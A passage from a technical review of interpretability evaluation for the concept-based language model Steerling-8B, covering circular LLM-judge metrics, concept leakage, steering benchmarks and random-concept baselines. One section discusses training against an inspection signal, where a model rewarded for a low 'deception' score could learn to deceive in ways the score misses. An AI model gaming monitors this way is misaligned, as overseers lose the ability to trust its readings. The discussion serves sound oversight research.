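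That further loss also pushes up concept contribution, the share of each prediction that passes through the module, because the closer *u* comes to its target, the less is left for the residual. Training also randomly drops out the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. A high contribution therefore shows that training succeeded in making predictions pass through the module, regardless of what the concepts mean.

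Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four. Multiplying a named concept's vector by the output layer's weights shows which tokens the vector promotes most. Mistral compares those tokens with the concept's name and description and rates the match from 1 to 5. The average of 3.77 is slightly below the level the prompt defines as "mostly represent the concept with minor noise".

Guide Labs points out that no loss in the main training run ties a concept's vector to particular words, but the labels still affect the vector indirectly. For part of the training, the software replaces Steerling's own concept scores with the annotator's labels, a technique called teacher forcing. When a passage about breast milk has the label "Infant feeding nutrition", the software adds that concept's vector to the sum, and the ordinary language-modelling loss adjusts the vector to make the passage's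 words more likely. Over many passages, the vector comes to promote the words that tend to occur under that label.

In trials on models of about a billion parameters, alignment reached about 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed on half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the company phased it out. This is good evidence that a model can score poorly on alignment. Its vectors can be a poor match for their names even when it has a full set of named concepts and does just as well at language.

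Mid-training is a partial exception to the claim that nothing trains alignment directly. In four short phases, Guide Labs added a loss that rewards the model for giving high probability to a concept's characteristic words when someone injects the concept's vector. Mistral grades something close to this. But the score had already reached 3.73 before mid-training, so the new loss can't account for most of the 3.77.

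The remaining circularity is that Mistral both wrote the names and judges whether the tokens fit them. The prompt describes each label as "human-assigned", which is untrue of nearly all of them.

These differences affect how to read the company's main finding, that all four metrics improve as models grow. Larger models with more training usually reach lower training losses, so the improvement in the first two metrics is roughly as expected, while the rise in alignment is more interesting.

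### The case for metrics that overlap with training

The paper presents each of Guide Labs' metrics as testing "a necessary condition for the architecture to be working as built", and doesn't claim that they prove the explanations right. That description is fair, and failing such a test can reveal a problem even when the metric is also a training loss. Late in the main training run, for example, the independence loss rose sharply. Guide Labs traced the rise to overlap between the named and discovered concepts and changed the training recipe.

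Testing on held-out text still has value, because Steerling has to recognise tens of thousands of concepts in passages it has never seen. If the annotator is mostly right about a concept, agreement with the annotator is decent evidence that Steerling detects it. But because the evaluation is circular, the score can't show whether the annotator is right, and evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

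The Guide Labs paper acknowledges that one language model can rate another's label as coherent even when no person would recognise the concept. Guide Labs tested its concept names for this problem in a two-phase blind study.

The study used lists of "lifted" words. A word's lift for a concept is

lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

or how much more often the word occurs in chunks labelled with the concept than in chunks generally. If "milk" were one word in 10,000 overall and one in 200 in chunks labelled "Infant feeding nutrition", its lift would be 50. The words with the highest lift form the list, after a filter removes very rare ones.

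In phase 1, nine annotators worked on 100 concepts, with a median of three people per concept. Each person saw only the word list, wrote a name for it and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% were a 3, and 17% judged the list incoherent or noisy. Annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

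In phase 2, eight annotators rated how well candidate names fitted the same lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where any name came from, the order was random, and nobody rated a name they had written. Each set included the Atlas name, names that two people had written in phase 1, and two distractors. One distractor was the name of a neighbouring concept in the library's subject hierarchy, and the other was a different concept's name that had a similar embedding. Where a second human name was missing, the company added a deliberately generic one.

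| Candidate | Average fit out of 5 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human name | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from the subject hierarchy | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

There were 1,025 ratings in total. The Atlas name beat a human one in 62% of paired comparisons (95% confidence interval: 58% to 66%). Counting ties as half would be the usual convention.

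 The paper doesn't state how it treated ties.

This is evidence that Mistral's names carry some information about the words they label. The distractors are names from the same library, so they should sound just as fluent, yet people rated them far lower. The Atlas names' lead over human names was also larger where the words were coherent (about 0.5 points) than where they weren't (0.22). If Mistral were inventing plausible names regardless of the words, its lead shouldn't depend on how coherent they were.

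The lead over the human names is less impressive than it looks. Mistral wrote its names from 50 to 100 tags, many of which were nearly names already, while the people had only the word list. Guide Labs acknowledges that some concepts also needed expertise the annotators may not have had. The sample also underrepresents science, which accounts for 38% of the library's concepts but only 10 of the 100 in phase 1, and the paper doesn't explain how Guide Labs picked the 34 for phase 2.

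A more serious limit is that the study does not use Steerling. The word lists come from labelled text and the names come from Mistral, so the results would have been the same if nobody had trained Steerling. They show that the names fit the words in the passages filed under them, but not that Steerling's internal units encode what the names describe.

Guide Labs tries to connect the two by arguing that people recognise concepts in lists of words and endorse the Atlas names, so an LLM judge can stand in for them when the words come from the model's own vectors. The last step is weak because the people in the study rated words from the corpus, and the paper doesn't compare human ratings with Mistral's on words from the vectors.

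### Explain and simulate

Researchers who label neurons in already trained models met the same problem earlier. Bills and colleagues established this approach to scoring in 2023, when they rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by how well a second model, the simulator, could use each description to predict the neuron's activity. Feldhus and Kopf list 11 studies that use this kind of score, and later variants replace the numerical prediction with a classification task.

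Explain-and-simulate scoring is less circular than having one model rate another's description, because it compares the simulator's predictions with the neuron's real activity, which neither model determines. If the simulator predicts that activity well on new, randomly chosen text, the description and the simulator together contain information about the neuron.

It is harder to tell how much of that information is in the description. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns. For instance, a simulator might predict, without reading the description, that a neuron is more active on unusual words than on "the", and be right for many neurons. If the same model writes the description and simulates the neuron, it may also link a vague phrase such as "formal transitions" to the words it was describing, when a person could not tell which words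 those were. The score would then overstate how much a person can learn from the description.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the simulator's predictions as a kind of label, since they are a model's estimates of where the named concept is present. On that view, explain-and-simulate has the same weakness as Steerling's annotator. If the simulator's predictions for a concept are wrong, a correct description can score low, and a wrong one can score high when the errors happen to match the neuron's activity.

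They also recommend scoring a description on data that wasn't used to write it. The method Huang and colleagues used in 2023 goes further. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it tests descriptions on newly generated texts, labels those texts with help from a model, and uses F1 as the score. New texts prevent the "tennis" mistake only if they include other uses of "court", but a generator that works from the name alone may produce only texts about tennis.

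### Do LLM judges favour LLM-written names?

The 50-chunk samples can't show whether Mistral favours its own work, because every tag and concept in them came from Mistral. Its strictness there doesn't rule out bias, since a judge can give low marks in general and still give relatively higher ones to text written by a language model. Detecting favouritism requires comparing its marks for LLM-written and human-written text of the same quality.

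In the blind study, people rated the Atlas names 0.48 points higher than the human ones. If Mistral's ratings of the same candidates showed about the same gap, there would be no sign of bias. If they showed a gap of 1.2 points, the extra 0.7 would need explaining. Guide Labs doesn't report Mistral's ratings of the human names, so its data can't show whether Mistral is biased towards the Atlas names.

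Even if an LLM judge agreed with people, that wouldn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because both could prefer the smoother phrase. Feldhus and Kopf observe that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but come without guarantees of faithfulness. The distractors in the blind study partly guard against this preference because they are equally smooth.

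Scores from an LLM judge are safer for comparing two versions of a model than for measuring how good either one is, because the judge may score names written by a language model too highly. Nearly all of Steerling's names were written by one, so a judge that added half a point to each such name would inflate the 3.77. It would also inflate the 3.7 and the 2.6 from the teacher-forcing trials by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

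### Breaking the circles

For detection, people, or at least an annotator with a different origin, should label some of the validation text without seeing the existing labels. Their sample should include chunks that the original annotator left blank. The AUC could then be computed against both sets of labels. In the milk example, the unit that had learned the annotator's habit would fall below 1 on the new labels, and the one that responded to infant feeding would rise from 0.70 to 1. Labelling 100 chunks for each of 100 concepts would take 10,000 judgments, roughly ten times as many as the second phase of the blind study. That is a lot of reading, but it would cost little compared with training the model.

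A metric that is also used as a training loss needs a reference point outside the training. For the concept loss, this could be the score of a base-rate predictor on the same validation set. For independence, Guide Labs could report a correlation, which doesn't change when one part shrinks. For alignment, the company has already provided a reference point by publishing the score from before the mid-training loss was added.

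The blind study could test the model itself with one change: annotators would see the tokens that each concept's vector promotes in Steerling instead of words from the corpus. The mix of Atlas names, human names and distractors would stay the same. If the Atlas names still scored well above the distractors, people would have confirmed that the vectors match their names. Giving Mistral the same sheets would show whether it is a fair substitute for the human annotators.

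Researchers can avoid reusing examples by writing the name from one set of passages and scoring it on another. The second set has to include passages chosen without regard to the unit's activity. If researchers again take only the passages that activate the unit most strongly, they may well get ten more about tennis for the neuron that responds to "court".

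## Detecting a concept and using it

If independent annotators relabelled the validation text and Steerling-8B's AUC stayed at 96.2%, that would be good evidence that its scores track the named concepts. It still would not show whether the scores influence what the model writes, because a network's activity can contain information that does not affect its output.

### Readable but unused

Much of the evidence that a network can encode a concept without using it comes from probes. A probe is a separate classifier, so its accuracy shows that someone can read the information from the network's activity, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) studied models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that a property such as verb tense didn't help with the task, but probes could still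 recover the property. Much of it came from the pretrained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input), and the later layers hadn't removed it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) measured how much BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, uses a property by removing information about it. They fitted a probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. The probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance.

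Guide Labs cites both papers in its case against probes, and adds that removal experiments don't fully establish whether a model uses a concept found inside it. One reason is that a deleted direction may carry other information too, so the damage can't all be attributed to the named property. The company's alternative is a model in which the concepts are terms in a sum that produces the output, so their effects can be calculated.

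### The exact split and the residual

The output layer holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each candidate token; call it *w*. To score the token, the layer multiplies *w* by the list it receives, entry by entry, and adds up the results (written with a dot below). It receives the named part *k*, the discovered part *u* and the residual *r* added together, so

token's score = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *r*·*w*

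The named part is a sum over concepts. A concept with score *s* and vector *v* adds *s* × (*v*·*w*) to the token's score. If *s* = 0.5 and *v*·*w* = 2.4, it adds 1.2 points. Setting the concept's score to zero and leaving everything else unchanged therefore lowers the token's score by exactly 1.2, which we can calculate without rerunning the model.

The words "leaves everything else alone" matter because the residual normally makes up whatever *k* and *u* miss of *h*, the list from the body of the network. Suppose the token "risk" gets 10 points: 1 from "Risk and Danger", 1 from the other named concepts, 6 from the discovered ones and 2 from the residual. If the module had missed the concept and given "Risk and Danger" a score of zero, the named part would lose a point and the residual would gain one. The total would still be 10, so the model would write the same word with a different explanation.

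In ordinary operation, a concept's score affects how the software divides up the output score, but not the output score itself. Concept scores affect the output score when someone edits one and holds the residual fixed, or when the residual is missing. The second case comes up in training, which randomly drops out parts of the residual, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in mid-training. This pushes the network to build *h* out of concept vectors, though the equation can't show how far it has done so.

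An exact split is also possible without Steerling. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the same method with ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compute the part of the network's activity that the SAE fails to rebuild, edit one feature, and add the leftover part back. If researchers fitted an SAE to the inputs of any model's linear output layer, they could split every token's score just as exactly. Steerling adds training that is meant to keep the leftover part small and the named part true to its names.

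Ismail and colleagues described the concept module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Steerling also has a residual, so its predictions can go through the concepts to varying degrees, which Guide Labs measures with a figure it calls concept contribution.

### What concept contribution counts

The release post puts the concept module's share of each prediction at over 84%, and the technical paper puts it at 0.876 after mid-training. The paper's formula is

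share = (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*|) / (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*| + |*r*·*w*|)

averaged over predictions on held-out text. The bars mean that minus signs are ignored.

If the residual contributes 1 point, the share is 90% whether the named concepts contribute 1 point and the discovered ones 8, or the named concepts 8 and the discovered ones 1. The share could even be 100% with no contribution from the named concepts, if the discovered ones reproduced *h* perfectly. A user who reads the named concepts beside an answer needs to know how much each group contributes, but the text of the release post and the paper's table of results give only the combined figure.

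In one trial, compressing the discovered concepts' vectors cut the module's share from about 0.90 to 0.80. Nothing else in the design had changed, so the discovered part had probably been supplying at least a tenth of the total. This is a weak clue, and it leaves a very wide range for the named part's share.

Ignoring minus signs also lets contributions that cancel each other out count toward the concepts' share. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The token ends up with 1 point, the same as the residual alone would give it, but the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%.

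The formula also uses one token's score at a time, but the model's choice of token depends on how the scores compare. If a discovered concept added 5 points to the score of every token in the vocabulary, the probabilities wouldn't change, but the module's share would usually go up. A measure based on the difference between the chosen token's score and the runner-up's would avoid this problem.

During pretraining, the share rose from 0.62 to 0.85. It was still rising in the last third of the run, when the named and discovered parts began to overlap. So the share can improve while the separation between named and discovered concepts gets worse.

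Removing the residual is a better test of use, because the prediction then has to come from the concept parts. Guide Labs did this to the finished model and reports "only a small effect" on several benchmark tasks, with the sizes shown in a chart. The company concludes that the model relies mostly on its concepts, "both supervised or discovered". That conclusion is reasonable, and the result is the best evidence in the release post that the model uses its concept module to make predictions. But benchmarks are a fairly coarse measure, since many only require the model to pick one of a few answers, and its free writing could change much more.

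In the smaller-scale trial, training without a residual did more damage. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation for a passage, levelled off around 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with a residual. Guessing would give 0.25. The residual may help a model learn and matter less afterwards, so the two results are compatible.

The same method could test the named concepts separately from the discovered ones. If Steerling kept most of its benchmark scores after losing both the residual and the discovered part, its predictions would depend mostly on the named concepts. If it kept them after losing the named part instead, it would hardly need the 33,732 concepts that have names. The release post describes only the removal of the residual.

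### Leakage

Even a large named contribution would mean little if the names left out some of what the scores encode. Guide Labs' own example is a concept called "sports" whose score also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic is still exact, because the contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing the score, but the name leaves out the gender information.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "sports" score is 0.9 on passages about men's sport, 0.6 on passages about women's sport, and below 0.1 on everything else. Every sports passage scores above every non-sports passage, so the AUC is 1. Suppose also that the concept's vector raises "he" relative to "she" by 2 points times the score. The increase is then 1.8 points on a passage about men's sport and 1.2 points on one about women's sport.

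The explanation for the first passage would be "sports: 1.8". The number is exactly right, but a third of the push towards "he" comes from the passage being about men, and that third alone makes the odds of "he" over "she" about 1.8 times higher. A reader would attribute the whole push to the topic. Someone checking the model for gender bias could go through the list of active concepts and find nothing about gender.

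According to Guide Labs, when a model predicts from its own concept scores, the language-modelling loss can push those scores to carry any information that helps predict the next word, whether or not the concept's name covers it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that concept models learn scores with information beyond their names, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent this.

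One remedy, from Koh and colleagues, is to train the concept detector separately and feed the true labels to the rest of the model at every step. Guide Labs considered this unsuitable at its scale because a model that never saw its own concept predictions in training would be unprepared to use them afterwards. As a compromise, it supplied the true labels half the time by the end of pretraining, then reduced this to zero over mid-training, so by the end nothing in the schedule protected the scores against leakage.

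None of the company's four metrics would detect this leakage either. The independence loss can even be low because of it. If "sports" already encodes gender, the loss penalizes the discovered part for encoding it too.

Testing for a suspected leak is fairly simple. A researcher would take only passages about sport, with similar amounts of sport in each, and calculate how well the "sports" score separates the men's from the women's. Without that matching, the women's passages might score lower just because they mention the game less. The AUC would be 1 in the invented example and about 0.5 if there were no leak. It is harder to know which leaks to suspect. A broader test would compare how well someone can predict the model's output from its concept scores and from the true labels alone. Any advantage for the scores would come from information that the concept names don't cover.

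### Training on the signal used for inspection

Soon after Steerling-8B was released, a reader raised a more general objection in a LessWrong post. The reader described the model as basically a diffusion language model with a sparse autoencoder before the output layer, plus a loss that aligns the autoencoder's activity with labelled concepts, and called this "an obvious example of The Most Forbidden Technique". In AI safety, the phrase means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Such training might improve the signal without improving what the signal is supposed to show. The reader argued that Steerling could therefore appear interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions.

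Guide Labs replies that the concepts feed the output layer directly, so anyone can calculate the effect of any concept on any token's score from a formula. This answers part of the objection. Steerling's concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces the output, so changing a concept's score at that point, with the residual held fixed, has a known and possibly large effect, which a probe does not guarantee.

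But the reply covers only the last step of the computation. Steerling has 32 layers below the concept module, and they may have determined the next word before the module assigns any scores. A formula for the last step shows how the sum divides up, but not whether the layers below used anything like "Risk and Danger" to produce the word. The reply doesn't address leakage either.

However, comparing Steerling's training with the forbidden technique seems a little unfair. The technique is most dangerous when training penalises a bad reading, for instance by rewarding a model whenever its "deception" score is low. The model can then earn the reward by deceiving in a way that the score doesn't capture. Steerling's concept loss rewards scores that match the labels on ordinary text, and a passage about deception is supposed to get a high "deception" score, so the loss doesn't reward concealment.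 The objection would be much stronger if a developer later trained Steerling to keep some concept's score down and then used the same score as evidence of good behaviour.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a dozen methods on detecting concepts, and most of them on controlling a model's text through steering. Researchers steer a model by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, then check whether the text moves towards the concept. The benchmark uses two of Google's open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from labels that a language model had given to SAE features.

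Language models also wrote the test texts, so each text's label comes from the instructions given to the model that wrote it. For each concept, the positives are GPT-4o-mini's answers to ordinary requests, with the concept worked in. The negatives are answers that the Gemma model under test gave without any special instruction. The evaluation set also has hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. Each concept has 144 texts for training and about 72 for testing detection.

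The steering test measured how well each method could add a concept to a model's answers to 10 everyday instructions. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

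| Method | How it gets its result | Detection AUC | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Average activity on positives minus average on negatives | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | The SAE feature with the best AUC on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
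| Bag of words | Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SSV | A direction trained to make the positive answers likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | Main direction among differences between random pairs of activity | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | The SAE feature that already had the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | Direction in which activity on positives varies most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of a trained classifier, summed along a path | 0.426 | not tested |
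| Input × gradient | Sensitivity of a trained classifier at one point | 0.246 | not tested |

All figures are averages over the layers. The researchers also steered by fine-tuning, which changes how the model computes instead of adding a fixed direction. LoReFT scored 0.741, full fine-tuning 0.676 and LoRA 0.615. The full fine-tuning score comes from the smaller model and only 20 concepts.

The probe is almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. The plain SAE feature is a much weaker detector but steers better than the probe. If we rank the eight methods that add a direction by detection and again by steering, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

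The two SAE rows give a cleaner comparison because they use the same SAE and differ only in the choice of feature. Choosing features by their AUC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues remark that better classification doesn't directly lead to better steering.

A direction that detects a concept well can be the wrong one for steering. Suppose a concept raises neuron A by 1, and unrelated noise raises and lowers neurons A and B together. The best classifier subtracts B from A to cancel the noise, so its direction is [1, −1]. Steering along that direction also lowers B, which has nothing to do with the concept. The right direction for steering would be [1, 0], which is a worse detector because it doesn't cancel the noise.

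The bag-of-words classifier reaches an AUC of 0.914 by counting words in the text, without using the model's internal activity. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. An AUC in the low 0.90s on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the model's internal activity. F1 scores also fell when the researchers made the concept rarer by adding negatives until positives were about 1% of the texts. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the score of ReFT-r1 dropped from 0.93 to 0.74, and that of the plain SAE from 0.77 to 0.28.

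Steering shows that pushing a model's activations along a direction changes the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept, since the model might never move along that direction by itself. A poor steering score is also ambiguous, because the concept's label could be wrong.

### The partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen think bad labels are the most likely reason for the SAEs' poor results. Wu and colleagues had also acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with labels based on human judgement. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each tag.

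They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a set share of the tokens, and scored how well each feature matched a tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that a separate score marked as unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Then they steered Gemma-2-9B with those features and rated the results with AxBench's method.

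On several forums, the features' steering scores were about the same as the LoRA scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. They were far above the original SAE result but still below prompting. The pattern also held at a layer that the researchers hadn't used to develop the method.

The results aren't directly comparable, because the concepts are different. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so they may be easier to work into a text. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for the presence of the concept, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. The method also keeps only the best 50 matches, whereas AxBench needed a feature for each of its 500 concepts.

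When the researchers left out the separate score for effect on the output, steering got only modestly worse. The remaining steps choose features purely by how well their activity matches the tags, so in this setting good detectors tended to be good controls, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that detection can be decent evidence of a causal role when the labels are sound and the match is strict, even though Wu and colleagues gained nothing from choosing features by AUC.

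### Steering Steerling

Guide Labs ran a test modelled on AxBench on a late pretraining checkpoint of Steerling, and again after mid-training. It used 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral, the model that had named most of the concepts, rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
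| Concept described in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steered, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steered, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The company was not happy with the first steering result. Quality suffered, and for roughly a third of concepts, the concept's score stayed near zero at every steering strength. The company associates this problem with rarer concepts. Yet this checkpoint already had the same concept loss as the final model (0.002) and nearly the same match between vectors and names, so its detection and naming scores did not predict that it would steer badly.

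The harmonic means in the table also overstate the model's performance somewhat, because Guide Labs calculated them from the averages. If half the texts were fluent but off topic and the other half were on topic but garbled, both averages could be decent without a single good text. The final model's figure drops from 1.148 to 0.963 if the harmonic mean is calculated for each text and then averaged.

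*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger test for Guide Labs, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. Steering raised the average concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. This is solid evidence that adding a concept's vector changes the text roughly as the concept's name suggests.

Successful steering is weaker evidence that Steerling uses the concept when nobody is steering. Part of mid-training taught the model to respond to injected vectors, with a loss that pushes a concept's score towards 1 wherever the software injects that concept's vector. The model may well have learned this response as a separate skill.

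Suppressing a concept seems the natural test of whether the model uses it, since removing something the model relies on should change what it writes. Nguyen gives an example in which the software removes a concept about landlords and tenants from an answer about a security deposit, but the figures above cover only injection. The result would also be hard to interpret, because the method in the technical paper both pushes the network's activity away from the concept and directly lowers the scores of all the words that the concept's vector promotes. Words such as "landlord" would become rarer even if the model had never used the concept to produce them.

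To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers would have to zero only that concept's own contribution, holding the residual fixed and without otherwise changing the word scores. They could then compare the effect with that of zeroing another concept with a contribution of about the same size.

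## Benchmark accuracy and explanation quality are different things

A concept's name doesn't affect its contribution to the output, because the names aren't used in the computation. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the 33,732 concept names in Steerling-8B, so that "Risk and Danger" becomes "Infant feeding nutrition". If a user then asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model gives the same answer as before. The contributions listed beside the answer still add up exactly, but the list now wrongly attributes the financial advice to "Infant feeding nutrition".

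Steerling's benchmark scores also stay the same, because a benchmark only compares the model's answers with the right ones. Benchmark accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model with decent explanations from one whose explanations are nearly all false.

### Which scores would change

Whether the shuffle affects Guide Labs' other scores depends partly on which names it changes. If it changes only the names shown to users, the annotator's labels keep their correct names, and matching concepts to labels by name gives an AUC of about 0.5. If it changes the names in the concept library itself, the labels get the same wrong names as the model's concepts, and the AUC stays at 96.2%.

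| Measure | Names shuffled in the display only | Names shuffled in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | unchanged | unchanged |
| Exact split of each token's score | unchanged | unchanged |
| Share passing through the concept module | unchanged | unchanged |
| Independence of named and discovered parts | unchanged | unchanged |
| Detection AUC and concept loss | worse | unchanged |
| Blind study of names against word lists | unchanged | worse |
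| Match between concept vectors and names | worse | worse |
| Steering, rated for the named concept | worse | worse |

Only the last two get worse in both cases, because each compares the name with something the model itself produces. The match between vectors and names should fall from 3.77 towards 1, the value for no relationship. The concept rating for steered text should fall from 1.247 towards 0.033, the rating for unsteered text.

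Accuracy and explanation scores also moved separately in Steerling's real training. Mid-training raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 29.8% to 46.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. The match between vectors and names rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. Guide Labs had added maths and code to the training text and hidden less of the input, changes that had little to do with whether the names were right. Earlier, in the main run, its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak while the share passing through the concept module kept rising.

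### Accuracy with random descriptions

Researchers have tried versions of this experiment on image classifiers, replacing meaningful descriptions with nonsense. One classifier uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. To classify a photo, the software compares the photo's list with the lists for texts like "A photo of a waffle" and "A photo of a pancake", and picks the closest. A later variant adds descriptions written by GPT-3, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the similarity over all the descriptions of a class. This raises accuracy and seems to explain each choice by showing which descriptions fitted the photo.

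Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They tested this on eight datasets that included birds, food, pets, textures and satellite images.

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of that class | 58.56% |
| A random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
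| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher. Roth and colleagues think most of the gain comes from averaging over many variants of the prompt, which gives a steadier estimate of what the class looks like. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description instead of the average. If the classifier were picking out details such as a round shape, that change should have raised accuracy.

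The experiment's conclusions are limited because the class name stays in every prompt and accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. The real descriptions also had some value, since adding them to a prompt that already had random words and a broad category such as "food" raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%. But the original gain of 1.2 points was not evidence that CLIP had recognised a waffle by its shape.

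### Random concepts in a bottleneck

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that a concept bottleneck with random, untrained concepts can pass all the information it receives to the classifier. A bottleneck is therefore a weaker test of the concepts than it looks, even though it has to predict from the concept scores without the class name.

Suppose an image network outputs just two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the right score for "waffle" is 3*a* + *b*. Someone inserts two arbitrary concepts, "furry" = *a* + *b* and "striped" = *a* − *b*. The final layer can still compute the right score as 2 × "furry" + "striped", which equals 3*a* + *b*. The explanation would be that the photo shows a waffle because it is furry and striped.

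The theorem covers the general case. The network outputs *d* numbers, and each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of them with random weights. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the *d* numbers, with weights *w*. The best classifier that sees only the concept scores can imitate it with an average squared error of at most

λ (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the network's output in any direction. The bound shrinks as *k* grows, and the error is zero once there are at least as many concepts as numbers.

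To fix this, Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. A final layer that can use only five concepts per class is much less able to undo a random mixture. They tested this on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and on the much broader ImageNet. The averages below cover six limits from 5 to 30 concepts.

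| Concept layer | CUB, 5 concepts | CUB, average | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, untrained | 68.91% | 73.44% | 41.49% | 61.97% |
| LF-CBM (an earlier method) | 53.51% | 69.11% | 60.30% | 67.92% |
| VLG-CBM (their own method) | 75.79% | 75.82% | 73.15% | 73.98% |

On ImageNet the limit works as intended, and the random layer drops well below both trained ones. But on birds, the random layer with five concepts per class still beats LF-CBM by 15 points, so a limit of five doesn't guarantee that an accurate model has meaningful concepts.

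The limit has a clearer benefit for what users see. Interfaces often list only the top few concepts, so the researchers deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. The figure was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit, and 49% for LF-CBM without it. A list of LF-CBM's top five concepts would therefore often have left out something that decided the prediction.

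VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds is also weak evidence of explanation quality. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced its concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the 76.67% accuracy of the ordinary classifier it was built on, while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

The fault lay in how VLG-CBM labels its training images. It assigns each concept to particular species and looks for the concept only in photos of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal, it can be marked present only in photos of cardinals, so a unit trained to detect "bird pizza" learns to recognise cardinals instead. Counting concepts doesn't reveal this, because one concept is enough to identify the species.

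When De Santis and colleagues had every concept labelled in all the photos, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did only slightly better when few concepts were used. Their own method takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the classifier's activity. It clearly beat random phrases when three to five concepts made up 95% of the contributions, but that advantage disappeared at ten or more. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

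They also measured how well each model detected its concepts. The relabelled VLG-CBM had an average concept AUC of only 62% on birds, yet it classified 69% of the photos correctly with five concepts. Their own method had an AUC of 90% and classified 74% correctly. A gap of 28 points in detection went with a gap of less than five points in accuracy. (Each method was scored against its own labels, so the two AUCs aren't strictly comparable.)

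Steerling has about eight times as many named concepts as there are numbers in the vector it splits up. Only a few named concepts contribute at any position, which limits how much information they can carry, but the discovered concepts and the residual also contribute. Together they can carry enough information that the model could score well on benchmarks even if its named concepts were arbitrary.

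### Equally accurate models, different explanations

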